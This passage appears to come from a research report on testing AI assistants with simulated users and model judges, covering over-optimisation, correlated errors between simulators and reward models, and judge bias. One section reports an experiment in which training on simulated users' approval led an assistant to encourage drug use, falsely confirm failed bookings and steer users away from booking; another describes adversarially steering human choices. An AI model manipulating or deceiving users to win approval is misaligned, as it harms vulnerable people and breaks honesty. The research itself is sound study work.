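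Rare, large errors can do more damage than frequent small ones. Suppose a second simulator is exactly right about 990 of the replies but overstates the effect of the other 10 by 6, perhaps because they contain a phrase that it associates with trusted doctors. Its correlation of about 0.86 makes it look better than the first simulator. Yet the highest-scoring reply will almost always be one of those 10, with a score of about 7.5, of which only 1.5 is real. If the developer checked this simulator by testing 50 random replies on people, she would have about a 60 per cent chance of missing all 10.

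These errors matter only when the simulated reaction is the evidence, not when the developer can check the reply itself against medical advice.

### A simulator that was too consistent

Training an assistant on a reward model is also a search, because it moves the assistant towards the highest-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates. If training goes on too long, the scores keep rising while people like the answers less, an effect called over-optimisation. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that simulated annotators can hide this effect.

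In choosing the better of two answers, GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65 per cent of the time, about as often as another human did (66 per cent). But its choices were far too consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one choice differed from the majority of three others from the same source:

| Source of the choices | Disagreement with the majority |
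|---|---|
| People | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 0.10 |
| 13 simulated annotators | 0.26 |
| The same 13, with 25 per cent of choices reversed | 0.43 |

The 13 annotators use several OpenAI models and differ in the format of the prompt, the examples in it and the number of comparisons per request. A random quarter of their choices were then reversed to imitate human inconsistency.

The researchers trained a reward model on each set of choices, then tuned assistants increasingly strongly to score well on it. When the choices came from people or from the noisy group of 13 simulated annotators, the assistants improved and then got worse. When the choices came from GPT-4 alone, the assistants did not get worse. GPT-4's choices also made best-of-1024 sampling appear much better than PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. But with real annotators, the PPO assistant beat a fixed reference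 model 55 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for best-of-1024.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent choices produce a less accurate reward model. Suppose that 90 per cent of choices favour answer A. Reversing a random quarter of them lowers that share to:

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

A is still the favourite, but its lead over an even split has fallen from 40 points to 20. With the same number of choices, the reward model gets a weaker signal and will make larger errors, which harder tuning then exploits. The reversed choices seem to have mattered more than the variety of annotators. Over-optimisation was strongest with both, but it also seemed to appear with the reversed choices alone.

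A simulator whose people differ too little could hide over-optimisation in the same way. If 98 per cent of simulated raters choose the direct answer and only 60 per cent of real ones would, the reward model gets an unrealistically clear signal, and the developer may think she can train her assistant for longer than is safe. Randomly reversing some choices would restore the right amount of disagreement, but it would affect every user and subject equally, while real disagreement may come mainly from people who like careful caveats. The simulation could then show that too much training makes the assistant worse, but not which users it would serve badly.

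The noise made the simulator less useful as a source of training data. Human judges preferred an assistant trained on the noisy choices to the reference model 43 per cent of the time, about the same as before that training (44 per cent). The figure was 50 per cent after training on GPT-4's consistent choices and 55 per cent after training on human choices. A simulator that is good for training may therefore not be good for testing.

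AlpacaFarm ranked training methods in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for the systems that Dubois and colleagues had trained. But all of those systems started from one small model and answered single requests. The researchers also selected the 16 of 34 human annotators who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary users probably disagree with each other more than these annotators did, so a simulator may need even more variety to reproduce their effect on training.

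### Improvements that people did not notice

An assistant trained in conversations with a simulated user can get better at talking to that simulator without getting better at talking to people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* measured this by training copies of one small assistant with different simulators. One was an ordinary language model instructed to role-play a user, and another was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat. In both cases, two other language models scored the conversations, and training pushed the assistant towards higher scores.

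The researchers then tested each assistant with both simulators. They also asked 283 people to write a blog post, story or personal statement with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better reply in each of at least five rounds.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator (0–100) | Score with the simulator trained on real messages (0–100) | Comparisons won against the original, with people |
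|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the simulator trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that simulator and by 12 with the more realistic one. People showed no clear preference for the trained assistant over the original, although the margin of error doesn't rule out a small gain. Testing only with the role-playing simulator would have made the two trained assistants look equally good, but people preferred the one trained with the more realistic simulator in 57.3 per cent of direct comparisons.

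High scores didn't carry over to people partly because of the simulators, but the scoring models probably also rewarded some things that people didn't value. The second assistant gained more than 20 points with each simulator but won only 58 per cent of human comparisons against the original. The same models scored both assistants during training, though, so they can't be the reason why people preferred one to the other.

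More realistic role-playing helped somewhat. Different language models judged responses to a set of real requests, and they preferred the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator to the original assistant in 55 per cent of comparisons. This rose to 60 per cent when the simulated conversations started with real users' opening messages, and to 61 per cent with persona descriptions. With the simulator trained on real messages, it was 68 per cent, and a larger version of that simulator raised it to 75 per cent. A larger role-playing model produced no significant gain.

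The human test covered only writing tasks, and the assistant was much smaller than those most people use. But the test shows why a developer should check what a search finds against a second simulator before believing it. If the second simulator's errors are unrelated to the first's, the antibiotics reply that scored 4.6 will score about 2.3 on average. A high score on both doesn't guarantee that real people would react the same way, because both simulators may exaggerate the same reaction.

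### Tricks that also worked on people

Some strategies found by searching against a model of human behaviour also work on people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), the researchers trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task. They trained a second model, the adversary, to steer those predicted choices towards a target, and then tested the adversary on new people.

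In the first task, people repeatedly chose the left or right square on a screen and saw a happy face if they had won a small reward. The adversary had to make them favour one square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each over the whole task. It did this mainly by rewarding the target square early on, until the person was choosing it regularly, and then assigning rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it and see them.

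In the second task, people had to press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one, and the adversary chose when the rare signals appeared. In the third, people played ten rounds of an investment game in which the adversary was their partner and decided how much to pay back. One version of the adversary was designed to earn as much as possible, and another to equalise its earnings and the person's.

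| Task | People whose choices trained the model | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the target 70% of the time, against 50% for an even split |
| Key press | 770 | 139 | They made 11.7 errors, against 9.5 when rare signals came at random |
| Investment game | 232 | 209 with the selfish partner, 155 with the fair one | The selfish partner earned more than a random one, and the fair one narrowed the gap in earnings |

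The adversary did better against the model than against people. In the first task, the model chose the target 76.4 per cent of the time and people chose it 70 per cent of the time. Measured from an even split, about three-quarters of the simulated effect carried over to people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from those whose choices trained the model. The adversary may also have exploited some of the model's errors, which would produce the same kind of drop.

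The model also had to describe human learning well. When the researchers built an adversary against a standard learning algorithm instead and then tried it on the model of human choices, the attack lost most of its effect, and the model chose the target only 58.1 per cent of the time.

The tasks were narrow, which probably explains much of the success. The model was trained on data from people doing the same task as those in the final test, and the adversary could change only the timing of rewards or signals, or the size of repayments. In the investment game, the training data came from rounds with random repayments, so the model had already learned how people react to generous and mean partners. Dezfouli and colleagues also kept the neural network small to reduce the risk of bad predictions in unfamiliar situations.

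They warn that an adversary can push the model into situations unlike any in its training data, where its predictions may be poor. They suggest testing the adversary on people, adding the new data to the model's training, and repeating until the desired behaviour appears. A red-teamer who searches through everything an assistant could write has far more ways to reach situations the training data doesn't cover, so she probably needs that human test even more.

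Image recognition shows that failures found by searching against a model can transfer poorly to people. Researchers can alter a picture so that an image classifier assigns it to the wrong category. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that such changes can influence people too, but affect machines far more. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, agreement between people and image classifiers on altered or artificial pictures fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of images and the available answers. If a developer had used an image classifier to search for pictures that confuse people, most of the pictures found would have confused only the classifier.

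### A behaviour model outside its tested range

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model given extra training on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The researchers kept back data from 10 per cent of the participants and measured the probability Centaur gave to the choices those people had made. The geometric mean of these probabilities was about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the same language model without the extra training and 57 per cent for specialised psychological models.

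Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on three experiments that were not in its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another added a third option to a choice between two, and the last used a type of logic question they had deliberately excluded from training. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the original language model in all three. Binz and colleagues concluded that it could predict and simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". Hullman and colleagues cite this conclusion as an example of a broad claim based on a limited sample of situations.

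Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested that claim on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. In one version, they deleted the instructions, leaving only the record of what happened in the task. In another, they replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J. In the most extreme version, they left only the participant's sequence of choices. They then compared Centaur's predictions with the choices people had made under the original instructions.

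If Centaur had followed the instruction to output J, its predictions would have fitted those choices badly. But it still predicted them better than the specialised models in all four tasks. It also did so without any instructions, and in two tasks when given only the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relied partly on patterns in the answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, instead of understanding the task. Its predictions were significantly better with the original instructions, so the instructions had some effect.

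The test does not establish that Centaur's predictions were wrong, because Liu and Ding did not give the new instruction to people and so had no human choices to compare with Centaur's. The prompt also still contained the person's earlier choices, many of which were not J. A good forecaster might conclude that this person wasn't following the instruction and would carry on as before. The result is still a serious concern for red-teaming, because a developer who changes the situation to see how people would react could get a prediction based mainly on how they behaved before the change.

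Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than producing a whole sequence of choices like theirs. Suppose someone chooses the left option 55 times, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and then chooses the right option 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the same model starts with the left option and generates the rest of the sequence from its own choices, it will never switch.

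Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar problem when they let Centaur make its own choices. In a task where the better option changed halfway through, Centaur was slow to switch compared with an artificial learner (not people), and in some runs it never switched. In a second task, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

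The second result conflicts with the original paper, in which Centaur scored about as well as people on the same task and explored about as much. The two teams used different measures, so each may have detected something the other missed. Namazova and colleagues' approach is closer to what happens in a search. Once an adversary starts changing the rewards, there is no record of how a real person responded, so the simulator has to continue from its own earlier choices, and errors can accumulate.

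Other critics tested more extreme conditions. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Another critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, reports wildly implausible behaviour after simple changes to an experiment. A search for the strongest reaction will tend to find conditions like these, even if they are rare in ordinary use. Centaur may still be the best available model for predicting the next choice in a familiar experiment.

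### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams and colleagues carried out a search of this kind through training, in the experiment where an assistant learned to encourage drug use among gullible simulated users. In each round, they trained the assistant to produce more of what had earned the simulated users' approval. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had been safety-trained. It also appeared in models from another family, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

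The simulated users were more realistic in some settings than in others. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, those who went ahead always had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings of the assistant. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. The false booking confirmations depended much less on an accurate simulation, because a real customer who can't see that the booking tool has failed might also approve of an assistant that says the booking succeeded.

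Some findings concern the assistant and its safeguards more than the users. Scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the harmful training. When only 2 per cent of users had been gullible, the scores were the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data, even as three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to prevent the harm. Discarding conversations that a second language model classified as harmful stopped the false booking confirmations, but the assistant learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

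These results give developers good reason not to rely on general tests after training on user feedback. But Williams and colleagues had no real users in their experiment. Real vulnerable users might not approve of harmful advice as reliably as the simulated ones did, and they might be harder to identify. A language model wrote the gullible users' backgrounds to imply that they were easily convinced or too dependent on the chatbot, although Williams and colleagues report that the effect did not depend on this exact description.

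Williams and colleagues cite some support from a study of real annotators, carried out at about the same time, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead people about factual and programming questions. Williams and colleagues argue that users should be easier to exploit than annotators, because the assistant can adapt to what a conversation reveals about the user. That is plausible, but misleading someone about a piece of code is very different from encouraging a drug habit, so the annotator study supports the general mechanism better than the claim about vulnerable users.

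### Testing for harm to vulnerable people

Williams and colleagues explain that testing with real users would have been very expensive and might have raised ethical problems. A developer who rejects simulated users may have no way to check before release whether a model behaves in the most harmful ways, such as encouraging a user to relapse into drug use.

The same ethical limits prevent her from checking the simulation. She might have records of conversations between vulnerable people and an ordinary assistant, like the consenting users' conversations behind DIAL. A simulator could reproduce those conversations accurately and still be wrong about how the same people would respond to a manipulative assistant, because the data contain no examples of one. Dezfouli and colleagues faced a similar problem and solved it by testing on people at the end, but their participants had only small payments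 at stake.

Hullman and colleagues describe proposals to simulate experiments such as the Stanford prison study, in which students played guards and prisoners, at new levels of ethical risk. A simulator's match with people in ordinary settings is weak evidence that it would be accurate in these experiments. The evidence is even weaker in a search for extreme reactions, because the simulator is most likely to be wrong about those.

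The developer can avoid part of the problem by searching for harmful replies from the assistant instead of harmful reactions from the simulated user. Suppose a simulated user who has recently stopped drinking asks whether one glass would hurt, and the assistant encourages him to have it. Clinicians can judge whether a real patient might ask this and whether the reply is dangerous. If they answer yes to both, the developer has a failure to fix, even if she doesn't know how many patients would follow the advice. Ranking replies by how much the simulated user drank afterwards would let the simulator's errors affect which reply looked worst.

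Fixing everything that upsets a simulated vulnerable user can harm real users if some of the fixes are unnecessary. Suppose simulated users become more distressed whenever the assistant asks directly about suicidal thoughts, but real users would not. A developer who trained the assistant to avoid the question would make it less likely to notice someone in danger. Developers should check this kind of result against clinical research before acting on it.

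Milder experiments can provide some human evidence. For example, an assistant could falsely confirm a pretend booking, and the researchers could record whether participants approved, then tell them the truth. This would test one of Williams and colleagues' assumptions at little risk. No comparably safe experiment can show how someone with an addiction would respond to repeated encouragement from an assistant they trust. The developer might learn this only from real conversations after release, when some users could already have followed the advice.

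## Errors shared by the simulator and the model under test

A search magnifies errors that only the simulator makes, but the developer can catch these by showing the results to people. This check can't catch an error that the simulator and the target model share, because the error never appears in the results.

Suppose a user asks whether she was right to skip her brother's wedding, and most people like her would prefer an answer that questions her decision. If the reward model scores the soothing answer higher and the simulator picks the questioning one, the developer correctly records a failure. If only the simulator picks the soothing answer, the developer records a false failure, which a human check would correct. If both pick the soothing answer, the developer records a success. The test misses this error, called a shared blind spot, because the simulator and the reward model both make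 it.

When the simulator serves as the reference, a test reveals a failure only where the simulator and the model under test disagree. The two are usually related language models, which tend to make the same mistakes. Some failures of the model under test will therefore stay hidden, however many simulated people the developer uses.

The claim about disagreement is true by construction when the test only compares choices. It doesn't apply to questions with a checkable answer, such as those about antibiotics. The rest of the argument depends on how strongly the simulator's errors are correlated with those of the model under test.

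### How much a shared error hides

Suppose the developer tests a reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers, and that the reward model and the simulator are each wrong about what people prefer in 10 per cent of them. If e is the error rate of both models and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e)

If the simulator and the model under test are each wrong in 10 per cent of pairs, both are wrong in 1 per cent of pairs when their errors are independent. When their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the proportion rises to 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4 per cent.

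| Number of pairs, out of 1,000 | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 864 |
| Only the reward model wrong | 90 | 36 |
| Only the simulator wrong | 90 | 36 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 64 |
| **Disagreements** | **180** | **72** |
| **Share of the reward model's 100 errors exposed** | **90%** | **36%** |

Suppose a simulator and the model under test each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each get 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the simulator disagrees with the model on 90 of the model's errors and the test misses 10. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the test misses 64. In general, the test exposes a share (1 − e)(1 − ρ) of the model's errors, where e is the error rate of each and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In both cases, the simulator is wrong in half of the disagreements. If the developer had people check a sample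 of the disagreements, they would find the simulator wrong in about half of them either way, so the check would not show her that the test had missed 64 errors instead of 10.

The developer can't detect the shared errors from the lower number of disagreements either. Two models with independent errors would also disagree on about 72 pairs if each were wrong only 3.7 per cent of the time, so the developer could easily mistake shared errors for accuracy.

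Shared errors can also make the better of two reward models look worse. Suppose a rival reward model is wrong in only 5 per cent of pairs, and its errors are unrelated to the simulator's. It will disagree with the simulator on 140 pairs, compared with 72 for the related model. The developer would conclude that the rival is about twice as bad, even though it makes half as many errors.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

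*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the question. It compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often they picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60 per cent, against 33 per cent for choosing at random among the three wrong answers. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

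Kim and colleagues found that two models gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the two models had no publicly known connection.

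The chance levels assume that all wrong answers are equally tempting, which test writers try to avoid. People who got these questions wrong would probably also agree more often than chance. The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is different from the ρ in the table above. A preference test offers only two answers, so two models that are both wrong always agree, and the relevant figure is how often both are wrong about the same pair.

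Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so their measure, CAPA, counts only agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

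Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer to a question, averaged over all questions. It uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models that are nearly undecided count as similar even if they lean in opposite directions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

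In the example with correlated errors, the reward model and the simulator agree on 92.8 per cent of pairs. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. If both models are certain of their choices, CAPA is (0.928 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.6, the same as the error correlation.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. These results again come from multiple-choice questions.

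The evidence closest to a preference test comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families chose the better of two answers in 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a public test for reward models. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.44. If a simulator's and a reward model's errors had that correlation, and each model was wrong 10 per cent of the time, the test would expose about half of the reward model's errors.

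None of these studies used simulated people to test a preference model. They concern question answering and judging, and the models answered as themselves. The pairs in RewardBench also have a fixed correct choice, unlike matters of taste. A persona prompt might make a simulator's errors less like the target's, since Marta's simulator is supposed to choose as she would. Kohli mentions this possibility but did not test it. On another task, rewording the prompt and raising the temperature left the correlation almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it.

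Some evidence comes from simulated users, but it concerns assistants completing tasks. In the shopping test by Seshadri and colleagues, GPT-4o succeeded 67.8 per cent of the time when GPT-4o also played the customer, about the same as when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and less than when Sonnet 4.5 did. Sharing a model with the customer therefore gave the assistant no obvious advantage. But the test measured whether the task was completed, not whether the customer was pleased, so a shared taste would have had little effect on the score.

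### Judges that favour related models

A language model that judges answers plays much the same role as a simulated person used as the reference. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key and marking the other models against it. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Judges also understated the accuracy of models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were wrong.

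Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern when judges read free-text answers. Nine judges decided, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered questions correctly. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama answered 51 per cent correctly and Qwen2.5-7B 41 per cent. For every judge, models more similar to it got higher marks, even after allowing for accuracy. This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that proving that similarity causes the higher marks would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

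Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text, is better known but less well supported. A model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, or may choose almost at random because it can't tell which is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments from four prominent papers with a control for this uncertainty, which accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference. With the control, half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant. The remaining bias may be small, but a developer should still avoid using the simulator's own model to write one answer in a pair.

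A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 requests. They trained copies of a small model, the students, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60 per cent and Gemini gives that same student 40 per cent, GPT-4o's figure is 20 per cent above the average of the two. The leakage score for a pair of judges is the average of each judge's excess for its own student.

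For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the score depended on how the judge was related to the model that had written the training answers:

| Relationship between judge and source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source was a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero for the GPT-4o and Llama students, even when each judge was the same model as its student's teacher. The score also fell to 5.2 per cent when the large models supplied only preference labels, choosing between answers that the student had written. That is closer to how developers train reward models, so the 23.6 per cent figure would probably overstate the problem for reward models. But leakage was generally worse for subjective questions than for those with a definite answer,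 and developers most need simulated people as a reference for subjective questions.

The judges recognised their own students' answers little better than chance. Removing distinctive style or formatting roughly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini, so a judge may be responding to familiar style or formatting without identifying its source.

### When people disagree

The simulator and the reward model may be least reliable on the same kind of question. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended requests, such as for a metaphor or a slogan. They had 25 people rate each answer and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers, then checked how well the scores from six leading reward models and four language-model judges followed the human ratings.

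Both reward models and judges agreed less with people's ratings where people disagreed most and where they considered the answers about equally good. Some of that drop is expected, because when several answers have nearly the same average rating, chance has more influence on their order, and any model's correlation with that order will fall. The drop also does not show that the reward models and judges made the same mistakes, since two models can be unreliable in different ways. But it is a reason for caution about the 150 matters of judgement in the developer's test, where she has no other standard and both of her models may be weak.

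The study by Jiang and colleagues is better known for its claim that different language models write much the same thing. In its most famous example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, and most compared it to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that one metaphor dominates but dispute how much the study established. Jiang and colleagues had checked whether answers to the same request were more similar than answers to unrelated requests, which is a very weak test. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs passed the study's main threshold for similarity. Ordinary pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remained.

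Jiang and colleagues also didn't collect answers from people for comparison, and people have described time as a river since antiquity. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared language models with people on creative tasks and found the models much more alike. The dispute is about how similar the models' writing is and doesn't affect the results on reward models.

### Why the errors overlap

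Reward models and simulators usually both start as language models trained on a vast amount of text. To make a reward model, a developer then trains the language model further on human choices. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differed in the values they rewarded, and traced the differences to the original language models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same amount of preference data from the same source. Training on human choices therefore doesn't erase what the underlying model had learned, and a simulator built on the same model may have the same biases.

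An older experiment on reward models for summaries supports this. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared reward models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in their later training with reward models from separate pretraining runs. When one reward model gave a summary its highest score, others from the same run also overrated it, while those from other runs scored it significantly lower.

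Mistakes can also pass between different companies' models when one company trains its assistant on answers from another's model. Jiang and colleagues suggest this and shared sources of data as possible reasons why models write similarly, but say they can't determine the cause because companies keep their training details secret. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so this later stage of training may add to the overlap.

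The simulator and the model under test can come to share errors most directly through the preference labels. *PersRM-R1* (2025), for example, describes a personalised reward model whose training data comes largely from language models, which write answers that match or depart from a user's style and then re-examine the labels on those answers. If the same language model also simulated the users in a test of the reward model, the test would mainly measure how closely the reward model had copied it. Where the language model was wrong about what a user wanted and the reward model had learned the same error, the test would count that error as correct.

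The same thing happens gradually if she trains the reward model on her own test results. Each time she retrains it on the simulator's choices, it copies more of the simulator's mistakes, and the two disagree less often.

The two models may also share a bias because people have it too, as with the liking for flattery in PRISM-X.

### One model's users look familiar to another

Different companies' models may also resemble each other in how they write as users. Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, tested this while working on *HumanLM* (2026), a simulator that their group eventually trained on real people's responses. They gave Qwen3-8B comments on Reddit posts and measured how predictable each comment was to it. For a comment of n tokens, the measure is:

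mean log-probability = (1/n) × Σ log P(token | everything before it)

The score would be −0.69 if Qwen gave every token a probability of 50 per cent, and −2.3 if it gave each one 10 per cent. Comments by GPT-4o-mini were about as predictable to Qwen as Qwen's own, although the two models come from different companies. Real people's comments were less predictable and varied much more. For example, in response to a post about whether politics and social media were ruining people's lives, GPT-4o-mini agreed or disagreed for a narrow range of reasons, while many people mocked the person who posted it.

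The developer could therefore choose a simulator from another company and still test her reward model only on familiar kinds of messages. But predictable writing does not by itself show that the models share errors of judgement, because the slang, jokes and spelling mistakes in real comments would make them harder to predict even if their writers had the same opinions as the simulated ones. The test also covered only one website and one pair of models.

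Wu and Khatua used the same method to train one simulator on 10,000 synthetic comments and another on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding each for producing text similar to its examples. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic comments but hardly moved on the real ones. Anyone who looked only at the synthetic data would have thought the method worked.

### Does mixing model families help?

The obvious remedy is to use a simulator from a different family than the target, or several simulators from different families. There is reasonable evidence that this helps. *Preference Leakage* found little bias even between distant members of the same family. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where language models checked product labels for an online shop, the average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. With error rates of 10 per cent, that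 reduction would raise the share of errors exposed from 42 to 59 per cent. This is a useful gain for very little work, but about two errors in five would stay hidden.

Kohli's results are less encouraging. In the preference task, the error correlation was only 0.11 higher within families than between them. In another task, where the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, the three pairs with the most similar errors all paired models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error correlation of 0.60, as high as in the example above.

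Adding more models soon stops helping. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Kohli's nine judges on the preference task, with a correlation of 0.44, were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2.0 independent judges. Even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1 / 0.44 ≈ 2.3.

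A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. Kohli's panel chose correctly in 92.7 per cent of pairs, and its best member in 95.5 per cent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. The panel in *SynthAVE* did beat each of its members, but a developer who doesn't know which simulator is best still can't assume that the majority is right.

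A red-teamer can get more from several simulators by looking at the minority answers. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so when the majority was wrong, at least one model nearly always disagreed with it. But no one knows in advance which model to trust. In Kohli's sentence task, where the standard was the majority view of 100 people, the nine models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and their majority answer was wrong on about 251 of those. People would have had to check all 681 to find these errors. The models were unanimous on the other 319 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong.

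Examining dissent, however closely, will not find those 29. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues more generally that averaging several judges reduces errors that differ between them, but disagreement can't identify an error that all of them endorse. Finding such an error requires evidence from outside the panel.

Another proposal is to use a different kind of model as the simulator, rather than a model from a different company. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that simulators trained to follow instructions all fall back on similar assistant-like language, and that base models, which have not had this training, keep more of the variety in human writing. Using a base model could remove the shared errors that come from assistant training, but not those that reward models inherit from pretraining, because a base model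 has learned from much the same text.

Whichever simulator the developer uses, she needs people to judge some of the pairs on which it agrees with the reward model. She could easily neglect this, because the disagreements seem the obvious place to spend a limited budget. In the example with correlated errors, the two models agree on 928 pairs and are both wrong on 64 of them, so people would find about 7 shared errors per 100 agreed pairs, compared with about 1 if the errors were independent. A random sample of 200 agreed pairs would usually be enough to distinguish these two cases.

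## Correcting simulated results with human data

The developer can use human answers to make her simulator more like real users, to check particular failures that the simulation turned up, or to correct a figure such as a failure rate. But if she rewrites her prompts until the simulator matches 200 people, it will probably match them better than it matches anyone else, so their answers will no longer show how wrong it is about other users. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Manning and Horton that avoided this problem by splitting the human data into two samples, one for choosing the prompts and one for measuring accuracy.

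### Simulators built from real conversations

Marta's persona prompt describes her in the developer's words. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used real people's writing instead. They used GPT-4o to turn WildChat users' conversations into 7,275 profiles, each with up to 15 instructions and examples from the person's own messages. One instruction is to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, with the example "hmm i think the older people".

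They then simulated 600 of the real conversations, giving the simulator either the person's goal alone or the goal and the profile. GPT-4o judged whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects. Adding the profile raised the average match rate from 24.2 to 45.3 per cent. Technical knowledge matched about 93 per cent of the time with or without a profile. For the other four (mood, writing style, pacing and ways of giving information), the average rose from 7 to only 33 per cent.

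The method might do worse in new conversations, because in 530 of the 600 cases the profile came wholly or partly from the conversation under test. Zhu and colleagues removed the examples taken from that conversation but kept the instructions. GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played both the user and the assistant, and judged the results.

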